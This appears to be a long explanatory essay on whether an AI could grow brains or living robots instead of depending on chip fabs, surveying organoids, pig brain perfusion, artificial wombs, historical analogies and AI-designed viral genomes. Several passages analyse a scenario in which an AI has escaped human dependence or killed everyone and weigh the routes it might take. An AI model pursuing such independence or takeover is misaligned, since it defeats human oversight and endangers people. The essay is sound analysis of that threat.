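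Qian describes two kinds of device that reduce cell death in organoids without real blood vessels. One pumps liquid beneath the organoid, and the other pumps it through soft channels inside the tissue. Engineers have also kept liquid flowing through blocks of gel centimetres across that contain other kinds of cell. In a developing brain, though, the channel walls can obstruct the folding and migration that shape the tissue. Many of the devices also hold only one organoid each.

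Transplanting an organoid into a rodent's brain works best, because the animal's blood vessels grow into it within weeks and its heart pumps blood through them. This blood supply probably explains why transplanted neurons mature much further than neurons in a dish. Transplants up to 4 millimetres across have survived, according to the 2026 review *Transforming Brain Organoids Into Functional Platforms*. They can't get much bigger in a rodent. A graft the size of a human brain would weigh about three times as much as a rat, whose heart couldn't supply it.

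The last approach is to grow several organoids separately, each resembling a different region of the brain, and let them fuse. Annie Kathuria's group at Johns Hopkins University has made multi-region organoids, each containing six or seven million neurons. Electrodes picked up signals passing between the regions, and the tissue contained a wider variety of vessel cells than the team expected, according to The Analytical Scientist's *Next-generation brain organoids mimic whole-brain networks*. Fusing organoids end to end avoids the limit on thickness because the chain gets longer without getting thicker. Reaching 86 billion neurons would take more than 12,000 such organoids, and a chain of them would have the same problem as the bed-sized sheet.

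### Why more tissue is not a bigger brain

Even if someone solved the oxygen problem and grew 1.3 litres of healthy neural tissue, it would lack most of what makes a brain useful. The review *Organoids* describes organoids as fragments of tissue that organise themselves, and warns against thinking of them as complete miniature organs.

One reason is that organoids often grow around many centres. In a fetus, the cortex forms around a single connected system of fluid-filled chambers, but a conventional organoid can contain dozens of separate chambers, each with its own small set of layers. A larger organoid may therefore have more miniature cortices, pointing in different directions, instead of one larger cortex. Researchers can grow organoids around a single chamber, but in the study that Qian describes, their walls were no more than 300 to 400 micrometres thick.

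Long-distance wiring also becomes more important as brains get bigger. White matter, which consists mostly of axons running between regions, makes up about 14 per cent of a rodent's brain, 30 per cent of a pig's and 50 per cent of a human's, according to Vrselja and colleagues. Many of the long axons in a human brain have a fatty coating called myelin that speeds up signals. An uncoated axon may carry an impulse at about a metre a second, so the impulse would take 0.15 seconds to travel 15 centimetres. The cells that make myelin mature more fully in transplanted organoids than in those kept in a dish.

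Many brain organoids lack microglia and the cells that form and support blood vessels. They also tend to have plenty of early-forming neurons but too few of the upper-layer neurons that form later. Most organoids don't develop past the stage a fetal brain reaches in the second trimester.

Lack of oxygen partly causes this, and supplying it late doesn't undo the damage. Vijakumaran and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers returned oxygen-starved organoids to normal air. Cells started dividing again, but one important type of cortical neuron remained scarce. Another study found that oxygen levels inside organoids normally rise between the fourth and sixth weeks, while neurons are forming rapidly, and that preventing this rise disrupted development. An engineer therefore couldn't grow a large block of tissue first and add vessels afterwards. The vessels would have to spread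 as the tissue grew, as they do in an embryo.

The tissue would also need a substitute for the sensory activity that shapes a normal brain's connections. Transplanted tissue can get this input from its host. In one experiment that Qian cites, human organoids became part of the visual system of adult rats with brain injuries. Electrodes could deliver artificial signals to tissue in a vat, but somebody would have to work out which signals a developing brain needs and supply them for years.

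### Keeping a whole brain working

Researchers have also taken brains that animals had already grown and used machines to replace the body's support. In the best-known experiment, Vrselja and colleagues at Yale University removed the brains from the heads of pigs that a slaughterhouse had killed for food. Four hours after death, they connected the brains' arteries to a pump. It circulated a warm, cell-free liquid containing haemoglobin to carry oxygen, while a dialysis filter did the work of kidneys.

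The team treated 32 brains in this way for six hours each, after practising on many others. The brains took up oxygen and glucose and released carbon dioxide. Their blood vessels widened in response to a drug, and far fewer cells died than in brains that received a simpler liquid. Individual neurons could still fire in slices cut from the hippocampus, a region important for memory.

But electrodes on the surface of the intact brains picked up no organised activity. This may be because the liquid contained drugs that dampen neurons, which the researchers had washed out of the slices before testing them. The team didn't want to restore awareness and had anaesthetics ready in case organised activity returned. The experiment therefore shows that machines can restore much of a brain's basic upkeep, but not that they can restore thinking.

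A later experiment did keep organised activity going. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury*, connected pig brains to a liquid based on whole blood within about 15 minutes of cutting off their blood supply. Brain waves soon returned, but in four of five brains they faded after three to five hours, and the brains swelled. When the team added a working pig liver to the circuit, the waves lasted the full six hours in all five brains connected this way, even though these brains had gone without blood for about four minutes longer than the others.

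The liver seems to have helped partly by making ketone bodies, which the brain can burn as fuel when glucose is scarce. Guo and colleagues call their study exploratory, and it used only five brains per group. It still suggests that a brain in a vat would need more than a pump, oxygen and sugar, and that it would also need a liver or machinery that did whatever the liver was doing.

The same team tested how long a brain could go without blood and still recover. After 50 minutes, brain waves returned in all five brains and lasted until the end of the experiment. After 60 minutes, they returned but faded within hours, and after 240 minutes they never returned. The four-hour delay in the Yale experiment would therefore probably have prevented brain waves even without the drugs. A vat would also need a very reliable pump, because an hour's failure could destroy a brain that took years to grow.

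Brains that never lost their blood supply show the activity closest to normal. In *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)*, Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues (2023) separated the circulation of the head from that of the body in two anaesthetised pigs, leaving each brain in its skull. A computer-controlled pump then supplied the head with blood for up to five hours. It copied the pulse of each pig's heartbeat because blood vessel walls respond to pulsing. Electrical activity on the surface and deep inside the brain hardly changed.

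Both experiments depended on animal blood or products made from it. Shariff's team needed up to 1.6 litres of extra blood from other animals over four hours. The Yale team used no blood cells, but the haemoglobin in its commercial oxygen-carrying liquid came from cattle. An AI without access to a slaughterhouse would have to keep animals or manufacture haemoglobin itself.

Bexorg, a company that grew out of the Yale work, now uses a similar process to test drugs in donated human brains that remain "molecularly active", according to BioCentury's *Yale spinout launches AI-integrated, whole-brain perfusion platform to de-risk CNS therapies* (2025). Bexorg claims to keep isolated brains going "for days on end" and to have completed more than 800 runs in eight years. That would be a large advance in maintaining isolated brains, but molecular activity is a much lower standard than the brain waves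 in the pig experiments.

Raising a brain for 15 years would mean keeping it healthy for more than 130,000 hours, rather than five or six, despite infections, blood clots and worn-out tubing. Bodies do this routinely, and machines may get much better at it. Guo and colleagues mention that isolated livers can already survive for one to two weeks. But every brain in these experiments grew inside an animal or a person, whose body had already built the hundreds of kilometres of vessels that the pump relied on.

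### Artificial wombs

An artificial womb does support growth. In 2017, a team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia put premature lambs into bags of warm fluid and connected their umbilical vessels to a device that added oxygen to the blood. The lambs' own hearts pumped the blood through the device. The lambs were about as developed as a human fetus at 23 weeks, and they lived in the bags for up to four weeks. Their brains kept growing and forming myelin at a normal rate. This is much better evidence than organoids provide that a large brain can keep developing outside a mother.

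However, each lamb had developed inside its mother before it went into the bag, so it already had a beating heart, a liver, a complete set of blood vessels and a brain with its basic structure.

Researchers have also started from early in pregnancy. In 2021, Jacob Hanna's group at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel took mouse embryos from the womb at five and a half days and grew them in rotating bottles until day 11, more than halfway to birth. Their brains and other organs began to form normally. But the embryos had no placenta to bring in oxygen, and like organoids, they grew too big to live on what diffused through their surfaces.

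An artificial womb for the whole of pregnancy would have to cover the gap between these two experiments. Replacing the placenta would probably be the hardest part, because it has to begin working while the embryo is tiny and keep meeting the embryo's needs as it grows thousands of times heavier. Engineers wouldn't have to print a network of vessels or design the cortex, because the embryo would grow both.

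A brain-sized piece of working neural tissue is likely to be easiest to grow as part of a whole animal or a child. Growing it without the rest of the body would mean replacing each organ that the brain relies on with a machine at the right stage of growth.

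## From proof that brains exist to a way of building one

Replacing a body one organ at a time would be a very long engineering project, and nobody has a plan for it. People who think an AI could do it anyway often point out that nature already grows brains. Inventors have reasoned from nature before, about flight, the Sun's energy and fertiliser, and the results varied widely.

### What an existence proof leaves out

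An existence proof shows that no law of physics forbids the thing. Nineteenth-century inventors knew from birds that flight was possible, so they could blame a crash on the machine's design, but they had no comparable evidence that a perpetual-motion machine could work. A natural example also gives engineers something to measure and take apart.

The existence of brains doesn't provide a design for building one, a list of steps, a cost or a date. An existence proof also covers only what exists, under the conditions in which it exists. The heaviest flying birds weigh less than 20 kilograms, so birds could not show that a 400-tonne airliner would fly. The evidence for that came from aerodynamics and smaller aircraft. Similarly, a brain that grows in a child is not evidence that one can grow in a vat. That takes further evidence, most of which so far comes from organoids and pigs.

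### Birds, the Sun and bacteria

Leonardo da Vinci drew machines with flapping wings in the 1480s. In 1799 George Cayley, an English landowner, sketched a craft with fixed wings to hold it up and a separate mechanism to push it forward. A bird's wing does both jobs, and separating them led to the aeroplane. The Wright brothers made the first controlled, powered flight on 17 December 1903, more than four centuries after Leonardo's drawings. It lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet, as Woolfson recounts in *A new form of life has just been designed in a lab*.

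No power station runs on fusion yet, more than a century after the astronomer Arthur Eddington proposed in 1920 that the Sun gets its energy by turning hydrogen into helium. By 1939 the physicist Hans Bethe had worked out the main reactions, and in 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb. In December 2022, a laboratory in California got more energy out of a fusion fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it, but running the lasers took about a hundred times as much energy as the fusion released.

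Engineers would not want to copy the Sun exactly. Its gravity holds the fuel together, and the fuel burns so slowly that the Sun's core produces less heat per litre than the human body. Fusion reactor designers instead use heavier forms of hydrogen, which react more readily, and heat them to about ten times the temperature of the Sun's centre.

Synthetic fertiliser came much faster. In 1888 Hermann Hellriegel and Hermann Wilfarth showed that bacteria in the roots of peas and related plants convert nitrogen from the air into a form that plants can use. The chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen in 1909, and Carl Bosch's team turned the method into a factory process by 1913. The process needed an iron catalyst, temperatures of 400 to 500 °C and around 200 times atmospheric pressure, whereas the bacteria use an enzyme at soil temperature. The bacteria contributed almost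 nothing to the design, because Haber could tell from chemistry alone that the reaction was possible.

Biologists have also tried to use the bacteria's method of fixing nitrogen. In the early 1970s they moved the genes for it from one kind of bacterium into another. They hoped to put the genes into wheat and maize too, but more than 50 years later no farmer grows a cereal that makes its own fertiliser.

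In all three cases, the engineers who got furthest used a different mechanism from nature's. If thinking follows the same pattern, the counterpart of the aeroplane is an AI running on chips, which already exists and needs a fab, while growing a brain corresponds to building a bird. In his conversation with Cotra about self-sufficient AI, Lee says we are nowhere close to knowing how to build a literal bird, with a bird's energy efficiency and ability to land on a branch (Cotra and Lee).

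However, people can sometimes use a living thing without being able to build one, as they have with horses for thousands of years. In 1978 researchers put the gene for human insulin into bacteria, and four years later diabetics could buy the insulin. Nobody had to invent a new way of making proteins, because the bacteria already made them. Using a living thing works well if the job is close to what it already does. Bacteria needed only a small change to make one more protein, but wheat would need a large change to fix nitrogen, and a brain would need a very large one to grow and work without a body.

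### Biology as a lower bound

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that natural examples understate what a superintelligence could build. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It treats biology as a lower bound on the possible, because natural selection is a poor designer. A mutation that improves an animal's chances of reproducing by 3 per cent, which is a lot for one mutation, takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Selection also struggles with changes that help only in combination. If a useful mechanism needs five genes and a tenth of the population has each one, the chance that an animal has all five is

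0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000

An engineer can make all five changes at once or start over with a new design, while evolution can only modify what is already there. For example, a nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the neck and back up, about 15 feet, because it took a short, direct route in the giraffe's fishlike ancestors.

Their best historical example is a lecture that the physicist Richard Feynman gave in 1959. Feynman calculated that all the books ever written would take about 10¹⁵ bits, and that at 100 atoms per bit they would fit into a barely visible speck of dust. He knew this was a safe estimate because DNA uses only about 50 atoms per bit. A two-terabyte memory card now holds about a fifty-seventh of Feynman's total in a space less than a millimetre across. His forecast was very good for its time, but the card stores its bits in silicon and is made in a chip factory, so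 in this example too, the mechanism people eventually built was unlike nature's.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that physical possibility does not prove that engineers will succeed. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could develop machines far better than cells, because they think solving the problem mostly takes thinking. If they are right, an AI could have hardware that grows, but it would probably have little reason to use neurons, which switch tens of millions of times more slowly than transistors.

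The physicist Richard Jones had examined an earlier version of this argument in Physics World's *the future of nanotechnology* (2004). Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of molecular machines, had argued that engineers with better materials should outdo the cell. Jones agreed that cells prove such machines possible, but not that the best ones would be tiny versions of ordinary machinery. At that scale, surrounding molecules constantly jostle every part, and surfaces stick together. Proteins make use of both effects, which would hinder rigid gears. Jones concluded that life is highly optimised for these conditions, and that the quickest way to build such machines was to borrow parts from living cells.

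That is encouraging for anyone who wants to grow hardware from cells, but Jones warned that biologists had life's "parts list" and little understanding of how the parts work together. In 2004, he thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to make a synthetic form of life better adapted than nature's within 20 years, and nobody has made one so far.

### Why the brain's complexity may not matter

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, draws a different lesson from flight in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. He imagines two people arguing in the late 1800s. One predicts that flying machines will arrive soon after engines match bird muscle in power for their weight. The other objects that nobody understands how birds soar, steer or sense small eddies in the air. Kokotajlo's research assistant collected figures for historical engines and found that the first person would have been right. Engines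 matched bird muscle around the time of the Wrights' flight, and most of the mysteries about birds turned out not to matter.

Powerful engines made flight easier to achieve. With an engine a hundred times more powerful for its weight, even a crude design would fly. Kokotajlo argues that larger neural networks and longer training could do the same for AI. Evolution would have produced a complicated, efficient brain even if a simple network ten times the size worked just as well, since a bigger brain needs more food and makes birth harder. The brain's complexity is therefore almost no evidence that AI is difficult. A critic who cites some property of the brain as an obstacle to AI has to show both that AI needs it and that engineers won't soon find a way to provide it.

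An AI on chips doesn't need blood vessels or microglia, just as an aeroplane doesn't need feathers. This is a good argument about AI on chips, but it gives much less support to growing brains, because living neural tissue does need most of these biological parts. A critic who lists them is therefore describing real obstacles. An embryo supplies them without anyone understanding how, but only by growing the rest of the animal too.

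Tissue also has no obvious equivalent of engine power, a single quantity that makes everything else easier as it improves. More oxygen, for example, lets tissue grow only slightly thicker. Money and laboratory space would allow more attempts but wouldn't make each attempt easier the way a stronger engine did.

Kokotajlo calls the precedent of flight weak evidence and asks for a study of other cases to see whether it is typical. The two cases here don't suggest a standard delay. A factory was making ammonia 25 years after Hellriegel and Wilfarth's discovery, while fusion power is still unfinished after more than a century.

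### Flies that grow into robots

Brains are not the only natural example in this debate. *the industrial explosion*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how quickly AI could expand the physical economy once robots can build more robots. In the comments, Vladimir Nesov proposes living robots instead. Fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days. An AI might therefore design fly-like creatures that multiply on cheap feed, then merge by something like metamorphosis into large animals that do physical work. He starts with 1,000 flies of 1 milligram each and aims for 10 billion robots of 100 kilograms each:

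1,000 × 1 milligram = 1 gram

10¹⁰ × 100 kilograms = 10¹⁵ grams

log₂(10¹⁵) ≈ 50 doublings, and 50 × 2 days = 100 days

The arithmetic is correct, but feeding the flies would be difficult. Their final mass is a billion tonnes. If they need 2 kilograms of feed for each kilogram they gain, they would eat 2 billion tonnes. The world cereal harvest is about 3 billion tonnes a year. Half the growth happens in the last doubling, so the flies would need a billion tonnes of feed in the final two days.

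Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the essay, has other doubts. Metamorphosis changes one organism into another form, and he knows of no case in which it combines millions of organisms into one. Larger and more sophisticated animals also take longer to reproduce, and Davidson isn't sure a designer could avoid this. It is also unclear how the creatures would take instructions, because there is no "fruit-fly-readable code" (a phrase from a footnote in the essay) to match the machine-readable code that lets a chip run any program.

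Another critic, in the comments under *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, objects more generally that the plan requires much more than the proof of concept shows. Fly populations double quickly, cows are large and people follow instructions, but no animal combines all three traits. Someone replied that the flies could carry microwave antennae to let a central AI control each one. That might solve the problem of following instructions, but no animal has such an antenna, so someone would also have to invent one.

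Davidson had a related exchange with a reader about fruit flies. The essay had described their doubling time as an upper bound on how fast robots could multiply. The reader objected that it should be a lower bound, since a superintelligence could surely improve on a fly. Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was wrong, but said it was unclear whether flies could rebuild a whole economy. A machine that can make anything might have to multiply more slowly than a fly. A natural example sets a lower bound only for the job it does. The human brain sets one for a brain that grows in a body over many years, but not for one that develops without a body, matures sooner or runs any program an AI chooses.

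Even if Nesov's creatures worked, they would not replace chips. He says in the comments under *If Drexler Is Wrong* that they would not need to think for themselves, because AIs on specialised hardware could control them remotely. They would supply labour, including for building mines, power stations and fabs. An AI with such a workforce might no longer need people, but it would still need fabs. Nesov says only that if biotechnology could produce the right kind of computing hardware directly, growth would be faster, because it would not have to wait for fabs and data centres.

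In a similar scenario from the post, a designer uses the storage capacity of DNA, about 215 petabytes per gram, to give a species the plans for a nuclear power station or a lithography fab, which its members then build by instinct. One commenter takes synthetic biology seriously but sees no obvious way for it to build GPUs.

Nesov also limits his claim. He points out that engineers could build a cheesecake the size of a city, but that doesn't mean anyone will. He adds that an AI running on today's kind of hardware might not be clever enough to design such creatures until somebody had built it far more chips. That would be a serious problem for an AI that needed grown hardware because it was running out of chips.

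### Whether AI could skip the robots

Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon AI could do without people by any route. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens (Cotra and Lee).

Most of their discussion is about robots. Lee expects physical technology to be slow, citing a company whose pavement delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier. The robots worked and the company grew, but they still haven't spread that widely. Cotra replies that AI might not have to wait for robots. Superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and machines in laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological devices that copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this path a very low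 probability.

Lee doesn't rule out biological machines. He suspects that steel and plastic may never match some abilities of living bodies, such as a finger healing after a cut, and that sufficiently smart AI would probably find a way to reproduce them. But he thinks this could take a different kind of technology that needs decades to develop. The ability to heal is a reason to want biological machines, but the difficulty of reproducing it is a reason to expect them late.

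Neither forecast is about grown computers. Cotra's 10 years assumes that companies automate both software and physical work, and her biological path starts with an AI that has a data centre and human helpers. Byrnes's AI, alone with salvaged chips, would be in a much worse position to follow that path.

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, suggests a better way to settle such disagreements. Epoch AI calls the doubling of fruit flies a nice existence proof but weak evidence by itself, since anyone can answer one analogy with another. It recommends defining a technology precisely, stating what the AI can do, and then estimating how long that AI would need. Similar analysis worked in 1903, when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful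 examples and says the failures might look less impressive. It also knows of only one public analysis that makes its assumptions about AI explicit, which is about solar power.

For a grown brain, such an estimate would have to separate the work an AI can do by thinking from the work that has to wait for cells to grow.

### What faster thinking can and cannot speed up

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some of the waiting would remain. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare it to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop stays the same, so the trip is only two and a half times as fast.

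They then list ways an AI could reduce the time spent on testing. It could find the answer in old data, look for a faster test, run many tests at once or build a device that works whichever theory is right. They cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early because its researchers kept improving their methods. How much these tactics would help with brains depends on the kind of work.

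**Designing proteins** is the most advanced. AlphaFold 2 and later AI models predict a protein's shape from its genetic sequence. Nielsen writes in *Which Future?* (2026) that their predictions are now good enough to be useful for design, though significant limits remain. An AI could use such tools to make better growth factors or a substitute for haemoglobin. Protein design might also help make electronics. In the essay *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024), McCarty reports that David Baker's team designed proteins that start the growth of zinc oxide, a semiconductor, and calls this an initial step towards biologically designed GPUs. A chip grown this way could in principle run an AI's existing weights, which neural tissue can't, but making a crystal grow is very far from arranging billions of transistors.

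**Genome design** has begun with viruses. Brian Hie's team at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two AI models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The models had learned from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. The team filtered thousands of candidates and built 285, of which 16 produced working viruses, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). Some killed bacteria better than the natural virus phiX174, and a mixture of the new viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to phiX174.

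Woolfson calls this biology's own Wright brothers moment. The result is remarkable, but a bacteriophage can't reproduce without a living bacterium, and the models had a natural virus as their template. Igiogbe (2026) reports in *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* that each design has 11 required genes. A human has about 20,000 that code for proteins. At about 10 cents a letter, the price McCarty gives, writing out the 5,386 letters of the phiX174 genome costs around $540, and writing out the 3 billion letters of a human genome would cost $300 million. An AI could save nearly all of that by editing an existing genome, but it would still have to determine what to change.

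Igiogbe asks how producing a working design differs from understanding why it works. Hie's team could manage without full understanding because they could test very quickly whether a virus killed bacteria, and about one design in 18 worked. With brains, the same success rate would mean raising 17 failures for each success, and some of the failures might seem healthy for years.

**Simulating cells** would reduce the number of tests, and Nesov's proposal depends on it. He expects AI to develop simulations accurate enough to find most design faults before anyone grows anything. One critic replied that building such a simulator would require so much biological understanding that only a superintelligence could do it. McCarty's account supports the critic. Nobody can predict whether the bacterium *E. coli* will make a working protein from a gene taken from the small plant *Arabidopsis*. Even *E.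 coli*, the most studied microbe, has hundreds of genes whose purpose nobody knows.

More than a hundred scientists were working on a "virtual cell" when McCarty wrote. He argues that computation alone won't produce one, because biologists must first measure much more about how real cells change over time. In February 2026 Nielsen still found experts sharply divided about AI models of biology, with some sceptical and others expecting artificial cells. Nielsen takes the goal seriously but says cells built from scratch "certainly aren't coming tomorrow".

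This limits how much an AI could do by thinking harder about existing data. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Einstein's general relativity, which careful thinkers could accept before the eclipse test of 1919 because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. But Einstein had a short set of equations and precise astronomical records, and nobody has either for a growing brain.

**Automated laboratories** can speed up the remaining tests. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have connected an AI model to a robot-run laboratory, where it designs experiments, reads the results and plans the next round. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* calls the speed unprecedented. Robots work at night and can handle thousands of samples, but they can also miss things. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose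 laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. To catch the problem, a robot would have had to notice an oily film on the liquid. A brain in a vat would be in contact with tubes and seals for years, so an AI would have to be good at catching such faults.

Robots can't make the cells themselves grow faster. At one doubling a day, a single cell could produce 86 billion cells in just over 36 days, but maturing and learning take far longer. Those delays limit how often an AI could try something, look at the result and try again.

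| What is being tested | Time for one round | Rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A new gene in bacteria | About a week | 520 |
| A changed gene in a mouse, followed to adulthood | About 11 weeks | 47 |
| Human neurons, followed until they look adult | About 9 months | 13 |
| A human brain, taught until the age of 15 | Over 15 years | 0 |

Running tests in parallel would let an AI compare more designs in each round, but each round would take just as long. A faster test would help more. For example, an AI might learn to predict from a brain's first few months how it would perform in its teens. But the AI would first need to raise some brains to that age, or find that mouse brains are a reliable guide.

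An AI could avoid many of these rounds by changing as little as possible. An ordinary embryo already works, so the AI would mostly need to test the artificial womb and life support rather than the genome. But the less it changed, the closer it would come to raising a child, with a child's slow development and independent mind.

### Rules for human developers

Human researchers could not test brains the way Hie's team tested viruses, since each failure might be a person who suffers. Several rules already limit their work. A 1990 British law forbids keeping a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days, though the country's fertility regulator has recommended extending the limit to 28. The United States has no such national limit, but since the 1990s Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines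 many institutions follow, says nobody should grow an embryo-like structure made from stem cells to the point where it could survive as a baby.

Fewer rules apply specifically to brain organoids. Researchers need consent from cell donors, and ethics committees review experiments that put human neurons into animals. These rules were not written for data centres, and some critics want a moratorium on selling computing done by human neurons until governments decide what to allow. Much of the safety screening for synthetic DNA is voluntary. According to Xinhua, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University responded to the virus experiment by calling for a legal duty to check orders for dangerous sequences.

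These rules would not restrain an AI that had already killed everyone, but they would limit the research it could draw on, because people are unlikely to have tested the later stages of growing a human brain outside a body before it took over.
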